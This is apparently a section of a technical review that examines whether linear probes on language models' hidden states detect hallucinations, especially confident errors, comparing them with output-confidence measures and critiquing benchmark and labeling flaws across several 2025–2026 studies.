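Errors on known questions seem to have something in common in the hidden states beyond the wording that provoked them. Different introductions to a question caused different errors, with an overlap of only 29% to 47%. Yet a linear classifier trained on errors from one introduction lost less than five percentage points of accuracy when detecting errors from another. Errors were much less consistent from one model to another. Among questions that two models could both answer, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%, and a probe worked better when trained on the model's own errors.

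The researchers then compared several ways of deciding when to withhold an answer. Their main measure was the share of high-certainty errors that each method caught:

$$\text{CM-Score} = \frac{\text{high-certainty errors caught}}{\text{all high-certainty errors}}$$

One version of the score counted an error as high-certainty only if token probability, the gap between the top two tokens' probabilities and semantic entropy all indicated high certainty. A looser version required only one of the three. The methods scored included prompts telling the model to reflect on its answer, two measures of how much its sampled answers varied, and an ordinary linear probe on layer 15. The last was the same probe trained on data with extra high-certainty errors added until they made up 65% of it.

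The prompts did worst, followed by the measures of variation. The ordinary probe did better, and the specially trained probe did best, beating existing general-purpose methods by 1% to 5%. The researchers selected the errors in a way that put the measures of variation at a disadvantage, as with the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues studied. The ordinary probe is a fairer comparison for the specially trained one, and it was already nearly as good at catching high-certainty errors as hallucinations in general.

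A detector can have a high CM-Score without being useful, since a method that withheld every answer would score a perfect 1. The extra training examples could also have made the probe more likely to flag any answer, right or wrong. The scores therefore have to be read alongside accuracy on correct answers, which the researchers also measured. They call their improvement slight and regard high-certainty hallucinations as an unsolved problem.

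## Do probes add anything to output confidence?

Probes that score names and dates clearly beat semantic entropy on long answers, but semantic entropy is a weak measure of confidence there. On short trivia answers, simple token probabilities sometimes beat probes, as Roy, Misra and colleagues found in five of the seven models they tested, the five largest (*Detection Without Correction*, 2026).

### Trivia questions in seven models

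Each model answered 500 TriviaQA questions, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the reference apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the question and at the next four positions, then reported the best result. They measured output confidence as the probability of the whole answer, adjusted for length.

| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
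|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 10% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 44% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

With 500 questions, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so confidence's lead over the probe in the three mid-sized models could easily be chance. Its leads of 0.101 and 0.081 in the two largest models are harder to dismiss, especially since the probe had the advantage of being scored at its best layer and position. Elsewhere in the paper, Roy and colleagues report these two leads as 0.157 and 0.087 and say confidence won in six models, but the figures in their table give the smaller leads and a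 count of five.

The probe was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on only about 400 labeled questions in each round and read only the first few positions, while the confidence score covered the whole answer. A model's output probabilities are computed from its hidden states, so a probe that performs worse than those probabilities has failed to extract information the hidden states contain.

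### A warning before the answer begins

Roy and colleagues argue that the probe's main advantage is timing. It can read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so a system could still look up the answer or decline to give one. Confidence in a whole answer can be measured only after the model has written it.

But the model's confidence in its first token is available as early as the probe's signal. That may be enough when the answer starts immediately, though it carries little information about the answer if the model is about to begin with "The answer is".

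The statistical support is also weak. In three models, the probe did better at the end of the question than four tokens later:

| Model | End of question | Four tokens later | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.038 |

Testing seven models gives seven chances for a fluke result. The Holm correction, a standard way to allow for this, requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. No result meets this threshold, although the researchers write that Pythia-1.4B's does. All three scores at the end of the question are also lower than the same models' best scores in the first table, so the signal was apparently strongest at some position in between.

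An early signal can still be used in a warning system when other signals are stronger, as long as the early signal beats chance by a useful margin. The scores here, 0.63 to 0.66, are moderately above the chance level of 0.5.

### Detecting an error without being able to fix it

If the direction a probe finds in the hidden states helps to cause hallucinations, steering the model in the opposite direction should correct some of them. Roy and colleagues steered along the average difference in activity between wrong and right answers, as in *HACK*, but only at the end of the question, in one layer, and at six strengths. They report that this corrected no errors in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

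Steering in *HACK*, by contrast, corrected up to about 22% of errors on facts the model had learned. Roy and colleagues did not separate learned facts from unlearned ones, and the smaller models probably lacked most of the answers.

A result of exactly zero is suspicious, though. The seven models made about 2,400 errors in total, and even a random disturbance should correct some of them. The rate reportedly stayed at zero even when the models chose their tokens with some randomness, which should have corrected a few errors without any steering. The steering may have barely affected the answers, in which case the test is weak evidence about what causes hallucinations.

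*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative test because it compares steering the neurons that best predicted errors with steering random neurons. The test used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four sets of medical questions. Steering the predictive neurons shifted the models' output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. That difference could be due to chance, and stronger steering didn't help. Targeted steering had no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, although some had fewer than 50 errors to test it on.

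One possible reason is that the signal is spread across many neurons. Probes that read 500 random neurons detected errors almost as well as the best probes, so changing a small group may leave plenty of similar activity elsewhere. Another possibility is that the signal accompanies errors without helping to cause them. A probe could detect errors in either case.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

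Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. They ran all 22 on Llama 3.3 70B and a few on 11 other models. They argue that much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations comes from flaws in the datasets.

In four of the datasets, the model reads prepared answers instead of writing its own, and the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one. A detector could therefore identify false answers by their style. Suppose the correct answers are short phrases from an encyclopedia, while a chatbot wrote the false ones as full sentences. A detector could score almost perfectly by flagging full sentences, but it would be useless on a model's own answers, which all have much the same style.

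To measure how well wording alone distinguishes false answers from reference answers, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that uses nothing from inside the model. It compares the words in the two sets of answers, giving more weight to unusual words. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used set of questions with false answers written by ChatGPT. It was 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

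This baseline can't serve as a detector because it needs the reference answer. A probe with a similar score to the baseline's doesn't necessarily rely on wording, either. The results for DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, which reads how hidden states change from layer to layer, are stronger evidence of that reliance. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers, but only 0.62 when the model answered freely.

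The other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, contain freely generated answers. On HaluBench, DRIFT and the older probe by Azaria and Mitchell each scored about 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. Token probability scored 0.56, and asking the model whether the answer was true scored 0.60.

Two problems make the probes' apparent win less decisive. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that their text-only baseline is at chance on this kind of dataset, yet it scores 0.77 on HaluBench in their table, so wording may explain part of the probes' success. The labels also came with the dataset, so the 12 models were apparently reading answers that other systems had written. The probability a model gives to another system's wording is a poor measure of how confident it would be in its own answer.

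RAGTruth tests whether answers are faithful to documents supplied with the question, not whether they are true. Both probes scored slightly below 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table includes a 0.39 and a 0.78. The 0.78 is for a method that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. If that figure is right, internal signals can do better on RAGTruth than they conclude.

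### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Many use ROUGE, a score based on how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and a model answers correctly in a 20-word sentence, the score is low and the answer counts as a hallucination. A detector can then do well just by flagging long answers.

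*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the effect of replacing ROUGE with a language model that judged whether answers were correct. Human raters agreed with this judge much more than with ROUGE. These are AUROCs for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions:

| Detector | Labels from ROUGE | Labels from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability (perplexity) | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |
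| Eigenscore, which compares hidden states across samples | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The three detectors in the table look about equally good with ROUGE labels, but semantic entropy clearly beats token probability with the better labels. Simple measures of answer length matched or beat some of the more sophisticated detectors. None of the three is a trained probe, but a probe could learn to rely on length just as easily.

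Probe accuracy also depends on the choice of questions. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results on simple true and false statements, with an average accuracy of 83% for Llama 2 7B. When they trained and tested the same kind of probe on models' own answers to TriviaQA, average accuracy was no more than 60% at any layer.

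Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that a model got right in about half of its ten attempts. Each question therefore had both right and wrong answers, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing which questions were hard. Obeso and colleagues got 0.95 on TriviaQA, but they kept only questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. A probe that recognized hard questions would do very well on that test without judging the answers.

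Pooling datasets can create a similar shortcut. Vankadaru and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86 for their probes, higher than token probability in all four models. But they combined datasets with very different error rates. Meditron, a medical model, incorrectly answered 74% of the questions in one set of medical exams but only 5% of those in a set of automatically generated research questions. A probe could therefore do well by recognizing the type of question.

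The published counts are detailed enough to calculate how well a detector would do if it knew only which dataset each question came from:

| Model | Dataset alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.86 |

For PMC-LLaMA and Meditron, the probes were hardly better than knowing which dataset a question came from. When the researchers trained and tested these probes within a single set of exam questions, the AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.61. Llama's probe clearly detected more than the dataset, since it reached 0.79 and 0.86 on the same exams.

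Model size may explain some of the remaining differences. On TruthfulQA, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.63 on a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.87 on a 72-billion-parameter one, though size made little difference on HaluBench. The amount of training data may also explain some of them, because Obeso and colleagues had far more than Roy and colleagues. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes came close to their best TruthfulQA scores with only 250 labeled examples, so a small training set may not be the reason the weaker probes scored lower.

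### A stronger baseline

Most studies compare a probe that has learned from labeled examples with a single confidence score that has learned nothing. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, made the comparison more even. They trained a baseline on everything available without hidden states, including the text of the question and answer, token probabilities and agreement between sampled answers. They then added a probe's score and measured the improvement:

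$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline} + \text{probe}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline})$$

Two small models answered cybersecurity questions in two tasks. In the recall task, a model read a description of a software weakness or an attack technique and had to supply its catalog number. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. The other task was multiple choice.

| Task and model | Probe alone | Baseline | Both | Improvement |
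|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Used alone, the probes did best on the recall task, but there they added almost nothing to the baseline. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe adds new information. However, the baseline left little room for improvement on this task. The same invented catalog numbers could appear in both the training and test data, so the baseline could memorize them, and for Qwen the number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The probes might add more when a model invents a number that isn't in the baseline's training data.

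Li and colleagues also removed the token probabilities and sampling measures from the baseline. The probe then appeared to add more, even though the combined detector got worse. Probes look more useful when compared with weaker measures of confidence, which is probably a common reason for impressive results.

### Comparing equally confident answers

The fairest test would use only answers that a model gives with high confidence, both correct and incorrect. If all the errors were confident but some correct answers were hesitant, a probe could score well by labeling confident answers as errors. The model should also write the answers itself, and the output baseline should be trained on the same labels as the probe.

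Tan and colleagues' study of errors that a model repeats in all 16 of its answers comes close, though they apparently did not limit the correct answers to equally consistent ones. On these repeated errors, probes had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same set of questions, and 0.69 to 0.79 when tested on a different set, both better than token probability. Adding the hidden states of a second model that read the answer raised the same-set AUROCs to between 0.81 and 0.93. One likely reason is that models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on fewer than 10% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong.

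The closest thing to a fair test is *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), which gave three models excerpts from company filings and asked for figures such as a percentage change in revenue. The questions came from the FinQA dataset. Each model answered each question once, then eight more times with some randomness, and an answer counted as confident only if all eight repeats agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of these confident answers were wrong.

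Wang trained the probes on all answers, then tested them on the confident ones. The table compares the probes with the best single measure of confidence and with a classifier trained on four such measures. Three of the four were based on token probabilities, and the fourth came from asking the model whether its answer was true.

| Model | Best single measure | Four measures combined | Probe before the answer | Probe during the answer |
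|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The probes beat the combined measures by 0.11 to 0.16, a lead too large to be chance in any of the models. This is the best evidence so far that hidden states can reveal confident errors that output confidence misses. The lead was largest when a model had found the right numbers but calculated wrongly, or had given the answer the wrong sign. It was much smaller among less confident answers.

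The difference would matter to a company that could check only some answers. If reviewers checked the 20% of Qwen's answers that the probe scored as most likely to be wrong, they would catch 45% of all errors and 40% of the confident ones. With the combined confidence measures, they would catch 38% of all errors and 25% of the confident ones. For Llama, they would catch the same share of all errors with either method, but 26% of the confident ones with the probe and 11% with the confidence measures.

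The probes did not work well on question sets they were not trained on. Probes trained on FinQA and tested on a second set of financial questions, or the reverse, lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC and usually did worse than confidence measures on the new questions. Each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors on the second set, too few to clearly establish an advantage for confident answers, even for probes trained on that set.

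Part of the signal may also have little to do with what the models know. In a pilot test that included answers of every confidence level, a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights still reached 0.63. That copy had learned nothing, so the probe must have picked up surface features of the text. Wang did not test a classifier that read only the questions and answers, so it's unclear how much of the probes' lead such a classifier would match.

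Most of the advantage was also present before the models began to answer. No false statement existed yet, so the early probe must have identified questions the model was likely to get wrong. Reading the answer as well raised the AUROC by about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma, and by almost nothing for Llama.

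## Do probes detect falsehood, or only whether the model is recalling something?

A probe can predict errors without detecting falsehood. Suppose a model is usually right when it recalls something about a person and usually wrong when it recalls nothing. A probe that detected only recall would then score well, but it would miss cases where the model recalled something real and still answered wrongly. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that current probes mostly detect recall.

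Their example is Barack Obama and Chicago. Text about Obama often mentions the city, so a model learns to associate the two strongly. It may complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which the researchers count as true. It may also complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" the same way, which is false because he was born in Honolulu. The same association produces both answers, so the hidden states behind them may look alike.

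The researchers call the second answer an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination depends little on anything the model has learned about the subject. For example, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might write that she was born in Portland because Portland is a plausible birthplace.

The Obama example contains a factual error. Obama taught law in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Changing "studied" to "taught" corrects the example without affecting the argument.

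### Sorting errors by blocking attention

Cheang and colleagues built 12,293 incomplete sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The missing part was always a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The researchers left out sentences about places, because a city, a state and a country could all be acceptable answers. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B completed the sentences, generating the most likely token at each step.

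The researchers sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject of the sentence. When a model recalls a fact, its early layers gather information about the subject at the subject's tokens. Attention in the middle layers carries that information to the end of the sentence, and the upper layers turn it into an answer. The researchers therefore blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If they hardly changed, the answer depended little on the subject.

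Their measure of change was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the set of probabilities before the block and $Q$ the set after it, then

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

It is 0 when the two sets are identical and about 0.69 when they have no possible token in common. Here is an invented example, which treats all the other tokens as one:

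| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama: "Chicago" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Johnston: "Portland" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

A wrong answer counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence exceeded the average for the model's correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. Mistral's numbers were similar.

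The hidden states of associated hallucinations resembled those of correct answers. The researchers compared the hidden states at the end of each sentence, at layer 25 of Llama's 32, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was about 0.2 both among associated hallucinations and among correct answers, because information about each person had made the vectors differ. Unassociated hallucinations were more alike, averaging about 0.5, apparently because their hidden states depended more on the wording of the question than on the person. In a two-dimensional map of these states, unassociated hallucinations formed their own cluster, while associated ones were scattered among the correct answers. Brain scans show a similar overlap between true and false memories.

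### Which errors the detectors caught

The researchers trained a separate probe for each kind of error, using 1,000 hallucinations of that kind and 1,000 correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama, along with two signals from outside the hidden states:

| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's tokens | 0.65 | 0.91 |
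| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral showed the same pattern, with 0.63 and 0.92 for the probe on the last token. With a cutoff of 0.5, Llama's best probe caught 87% of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated ones, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Training the probe on a mixture of the two kinds lowered its AUROC on unassociated hallucinations from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

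Popularity here means the number of visits to the person's Wikipedia page. That number alone did almost as well as the probes on unassociated hallucinations, so in those cases the probes may largely have been detecting how obscure the person is.

The probes outperformed output probability by more on associated hallucinations (0.20) than on unassociated ones (0.07). On associated hallucinations, output probability was no better than chance, and agreement among five sampled answers reached only 0.62. Based on the paper's own figures, hidden states seem to add the most where output confidence fails, but not enough to make a dependable detector.

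Training a model to decline these questions ran into the same difficulty. The researchers trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to one kind of hallucination, while still answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. After training on unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but after training on associated ones, it refused only 33%. The model trained on unassociated hallucinations also refused 28% of the questions that led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. It had learned to refuse when it recalled little, which didn't help it distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers.

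Associated hallucinations are concentrated among well-known people. The researchers divided Llama's subjects into three groups by popularity:

| Popularity | Correct | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Among the most popular subjects, associated hallucinations made up about 29% of the errors, compared with about 1% among the least popular. People presumably ask chatbots about famous subjects more often than obscure ones, so a test with many obscure subjects could make a probe look better than it would be in everyday use. Even among the most popular subjects, though, most errors were of the kind that probes detect well.

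### How far the labels decide the result

The labels depend on attention to the subject, so some of the later findings follow from the sorting. One such finding is that more information flows from the subject in associated hallucinations than in unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer another test as independent confirmation. They corrupted the subject's hidden states, which changed correct answers and associated hallucinations a lot, but unassociated ones less. However, those hidden states influence the answer through attention. If blocking that attention barely changes an answer, corrupting the states should barely change it either, so this test is less independent than it seems.

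The detection results are better evidence, because a probe could have used other information to tell associated hallucinations from correct answers. But the cutoff complicates even these. Suppose half of the correct answers fall below their own average divergence. Every associated hallucination is above that average by definition, so it depends on the subject more than half of the correct answers do. If associated hallucinations are otherwise indistinguishable from the upper half, a detector that measured only this dependence, and treated *more* of it as suspicious, would have an AUROC of

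$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

This is higher than any of the probes reached. The 0.69 therefore need not reflect any knowledge of what is true.

The mix of questions may matter too. A model can invent a plausible birth date for anyone. If most unassociated hallucinations came from one type of question, a probe could catch many of them by recognizing that type of question, as it could with the pooled medical datasets that Vankadaru and colleagues used.

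A probe might still be able to separate two groups that overlap. Llama's hidden states have so many dimensions that two groups can look thoroughly mixed on a map or by a general measure of clustering, yet differ consistently in one direction. The main probe read only the last layer and had 2,000 training examples. It also apparently read the model's state before the answer, whereas other researchers have found the strongest signal at the answer's tokens. A probe might do better if it had more training data and read a middle layer at those tokens.

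Probes have done better on other confident errors, such as those that models repeated every time in Tan and colleagues' study and those in Wang's study of company filings. But the filing errors included arithmetic mistakes, which may not involve a misleading association with the subject. "High-certainty" and "associated" errors are different categories, so a probe that detects one kind may not detect the other.

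Cheang and colleagues have moderated their claim. In the first version of their paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), they wrote that "LLMs do not encode truthfulness in their hidden states". In the July 2026 version, they say that internal states *mainly* reflect recall, which their experiments support better.

### Recognizing a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that models represent whether they recognize a subject. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state down into a few directions from a large learned collection. Many of these directions, or features, correspond to something a person can identify in the text.

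Researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost exclusively for known subjects and others almost exclusively for unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan", *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented names "Michael Joordan", *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

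The features also affected the model's behavior. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-subject feature in a small Gemma chat model, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening this feature could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-subject feature led it to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Random features, used as a comparison, did not have these effects.

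The unknown-subject feature worked partly by reducing attention to the subject, particularly in the attention heads that retrieve facts. This fits well with the paper by Cheang and colleagues, who used attention to the subject to define their two kinds of hallucination. When a model doesn't recognize a name, little information flows from that name, and any answer the model gives will probably be an unassociated hallucination. When the model does recognize the name, more information can flow, but that information may be wrong.

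Recognition can therefore cause errors as well as prevent them. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, cites work by Lindsey and colleagues that traced hallucinations to "known answer" features activating when they shouldn't have. For example, a model might recognize a researcher's name, fail to recall any of their papers, and name someone else's paper instead of declining to answer.

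Brzezinka compared recognition and correctness in four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, by asking them about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 who don't exist. Before the models answered, probes separated famous athletes from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Yet under the strictest marking, even the largest model got all five of its answers fully correct for only 19 of the famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. In a typical error, a model correctly identified the soccer player Robert Lewandowski but credited him with a world championship he never won.

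Separating right from wrong answers about the famous athletes was much harder. In the eight comparisons with enough answers of each kind, the AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. Three were below the score a probe reached on randomly shuffled labels. The 0.93 came from the largest model and is uncertain because that model got only nine athletes wrong. These results are consistent with probes detecting familiarity far more easily than truth, but 42 athletes are too few to show that the models have no truth signal.

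The follow-up, Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), found that strengthening or weakening a familiarity direction in Gemma 4 12B controlled how often the model declined to answer. Refusals rose from 24% to 100% for well-known subjects and fell from 73% to 0% for unknown ones. In two other models, familiarity still helped predict errors after controlling for the subject's popularity. A measure of familiarity can therefore help decide when to look something up, even if it can't show whether an answer is correct.

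Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that seems closer to uncertainty about an answer. It responded to text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause remained under investigation. Among the questions the model answered, the feature's activity before the answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. But the questions covered obscure subjects as well as famous ones, so the feature might mostly have predicted errors about subjects the model didn't know.

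### Negation as a test

Adding the word "not" is a simple way to test whether probes detect only the strength of an association. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" link the same two strongly associated names, but only the first is true. A probe that had learned to treat strong associations as true would therefore get negated statements backward.

Probes on early layers detect only association. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without "not" and tested them on the negated versions. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on statements without "not". But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements as truer than true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both kinds of statement. The middle layers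 therefore represent something more than association, which is the best evidence against a strong version of Cheang and colleagues' claim.

Marks and Tegmark had earlier reported directions in hidden states that separate true statements from false ones across topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording could explain this by training classifiers on the words alone. In one test, the training statements were about cities, with and without "not", and the test statements were negated statements about Spanish translations. The word-only accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, while Marks and Tegmark's probes had reached 96% and 99% on two sizes of Llama 2.

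Probes did much worse in another test, where Marks and Tegmark trained them on statements that one number is larger than another and tested them on statements that one is smaller. A classifier using only the words got every test statement wrong. The probe was right 7% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter one, so on the smaller model it had learned little beyond what the wording contained.

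*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) may explain these mixed results. It proposes that some directions represent truth in general, while others work only for certain subjects or kinds of statement. In its tests, probes transferred well between most types of truth, including definitions, logic and ethics, but failed on two types of lying, one of which was telling people what they wanted to hear. Probes trained on all the types together did well on every type. On this view, a probe trained on one kind of error may find a narrow direction even though a broader one exists.

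None of these tests shows whether probes can detect associated hallucinations. Most false statements in such datasets pair things that have little to do with each other. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 on a set that includes "Berlin" as the capital of France. A probe could succeed on that item by detecting that France is linked much more strongly to Paris than to Berlin. "Sydney" as the capital of Australia would be a harder test, because Sydney is strongly linked to Australia. The set's 400 items are also based on only 78 facts, so the same facts may have appeared in both training and testing.

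A model that can generally tell true statements from false ones can still be wrong about particular facts. If it has learned that Obama was born in Chicago, a probe that perfectly detected what the model treats as true would mark "Obama was born in Chicago" as true and "Obama was not born in Chicago" as false. What the model treats as true can also depend on the conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which one model's assertion shifted another model's internal representation of whether a claim was true, and reports a similar result of its own for short factual answers.

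### Making the association stronger

Cheang and colleagues inferred the strength of an association from attention, whereas Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled it directly in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and an employer's city, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. They linked surnames to some of these facts, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace, and could set the probability that a person's surname determined the fact.

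When surnames carried no information, several detectors worked well, including linear probes. They became much worse as the association grew stronger, and at a probability of 0.9 most were of little use. Models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also did so less often, and increasing their size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help. Because the researchers changed only the strength of the association, this is stronger evidence that associations cause the problem than a comparison of naturally occurring errors would be.

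Suppose a model learns that people with a certain surname usually come from a certain city. For somebody it has never read about, the surname is real evidence and often gives the right answer. If this person is an exception, nothing in the model could reveal it. A probe might still detect that the model had never read about the person, but the confident guess from the surname seems to hide that too.

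The researchers found a similar pattern in larger models, using questions from SimpleQA. They estimated the strength of an association from how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 gave more consistent answers and higher confidence ratings when the names appeared together more often. For two open models with 20 and 30 billion parameters, every detector the researchers tried became less accurate as the names appeared together more often. In the group where they appeared together most often, most detectors were barely better than chance.

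This makes it less likely that Cheang and colleagues' result is limited to small models. But it is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because names that often appear together may come from different kinds of question. The researchers could examine hidden states only in the open models, so their GPT-5 results are only about confidence.

### Reading the question and the answer

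In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied what information probes use to classify an answer as true or false. They tested 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Like Cheang and colleagues, they blocked attention to the important words in the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", but they measured whether this changed the probe's classification rather than the model's answer.

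The probe's verdict changed for some answers, which means that the probe had been using information from the question. These answers were more often correct and more often about popular subjects. The other answers, which were more often about obscure subjects, got the same verdict even when the researchers deleted the question and gave the model only the answer.

The second group is hard to reconcile with the view that probes detect truth, because "Columbia" is neither right nor wrong without a question. A longer answer might contain other claims that the model can check, but the probe might also be responding to how common, specific or fluent the answer is. These features can predict errors without indicating whether the answer fits the question.

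The first group looks more promising because a truth signal should depend on both the question and the answer. Luo and colleagues tested it by keeping correct answers but changing the subject of each question so that the answer became wrong. The probe's classification often changed. However, a randomly chosen subject usually has little to do with the original answer, so a probe that detected only whether the subject and answer were associated could also pass this test. A stricter test would use new subjects that are strongly associated with the answer but still make it wrong.

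Treating the two groups differently improved detection. For Llama 3 8B, the best version of the method raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions. An ordinary probe therefore misses some of the useful information in the hidden states. But Luo and colleagues didn't report results for associated hallucinations separately, so the improvement could have come mostly from the errors that are easier to detect.

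### Does the model also have the right answer?

A probe's ability to catch an associated hallucination may depend on what else the model has stored. If the model has learned only that Obama was born in Chicago, it may have stored nothing that contradicts the claim. If it has also stored Honolulu as his birthplace, its hidden states might contain some trace of that competing answer. Cheang and colleagues give both cases the same label.

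Simhi and colleagues' *HACK* experiments give some reason for optimism about the second case, because errors that models made despite knowing the answer seemed to share some internal trace. But the researchers didn't sort the errors by how strongly they depended on the subject. An experiment that sorted errors both by this and by whether the model knew the answer could show whether a probe can distinguish "Chicago" from "Honolulu" when the model has stored both.
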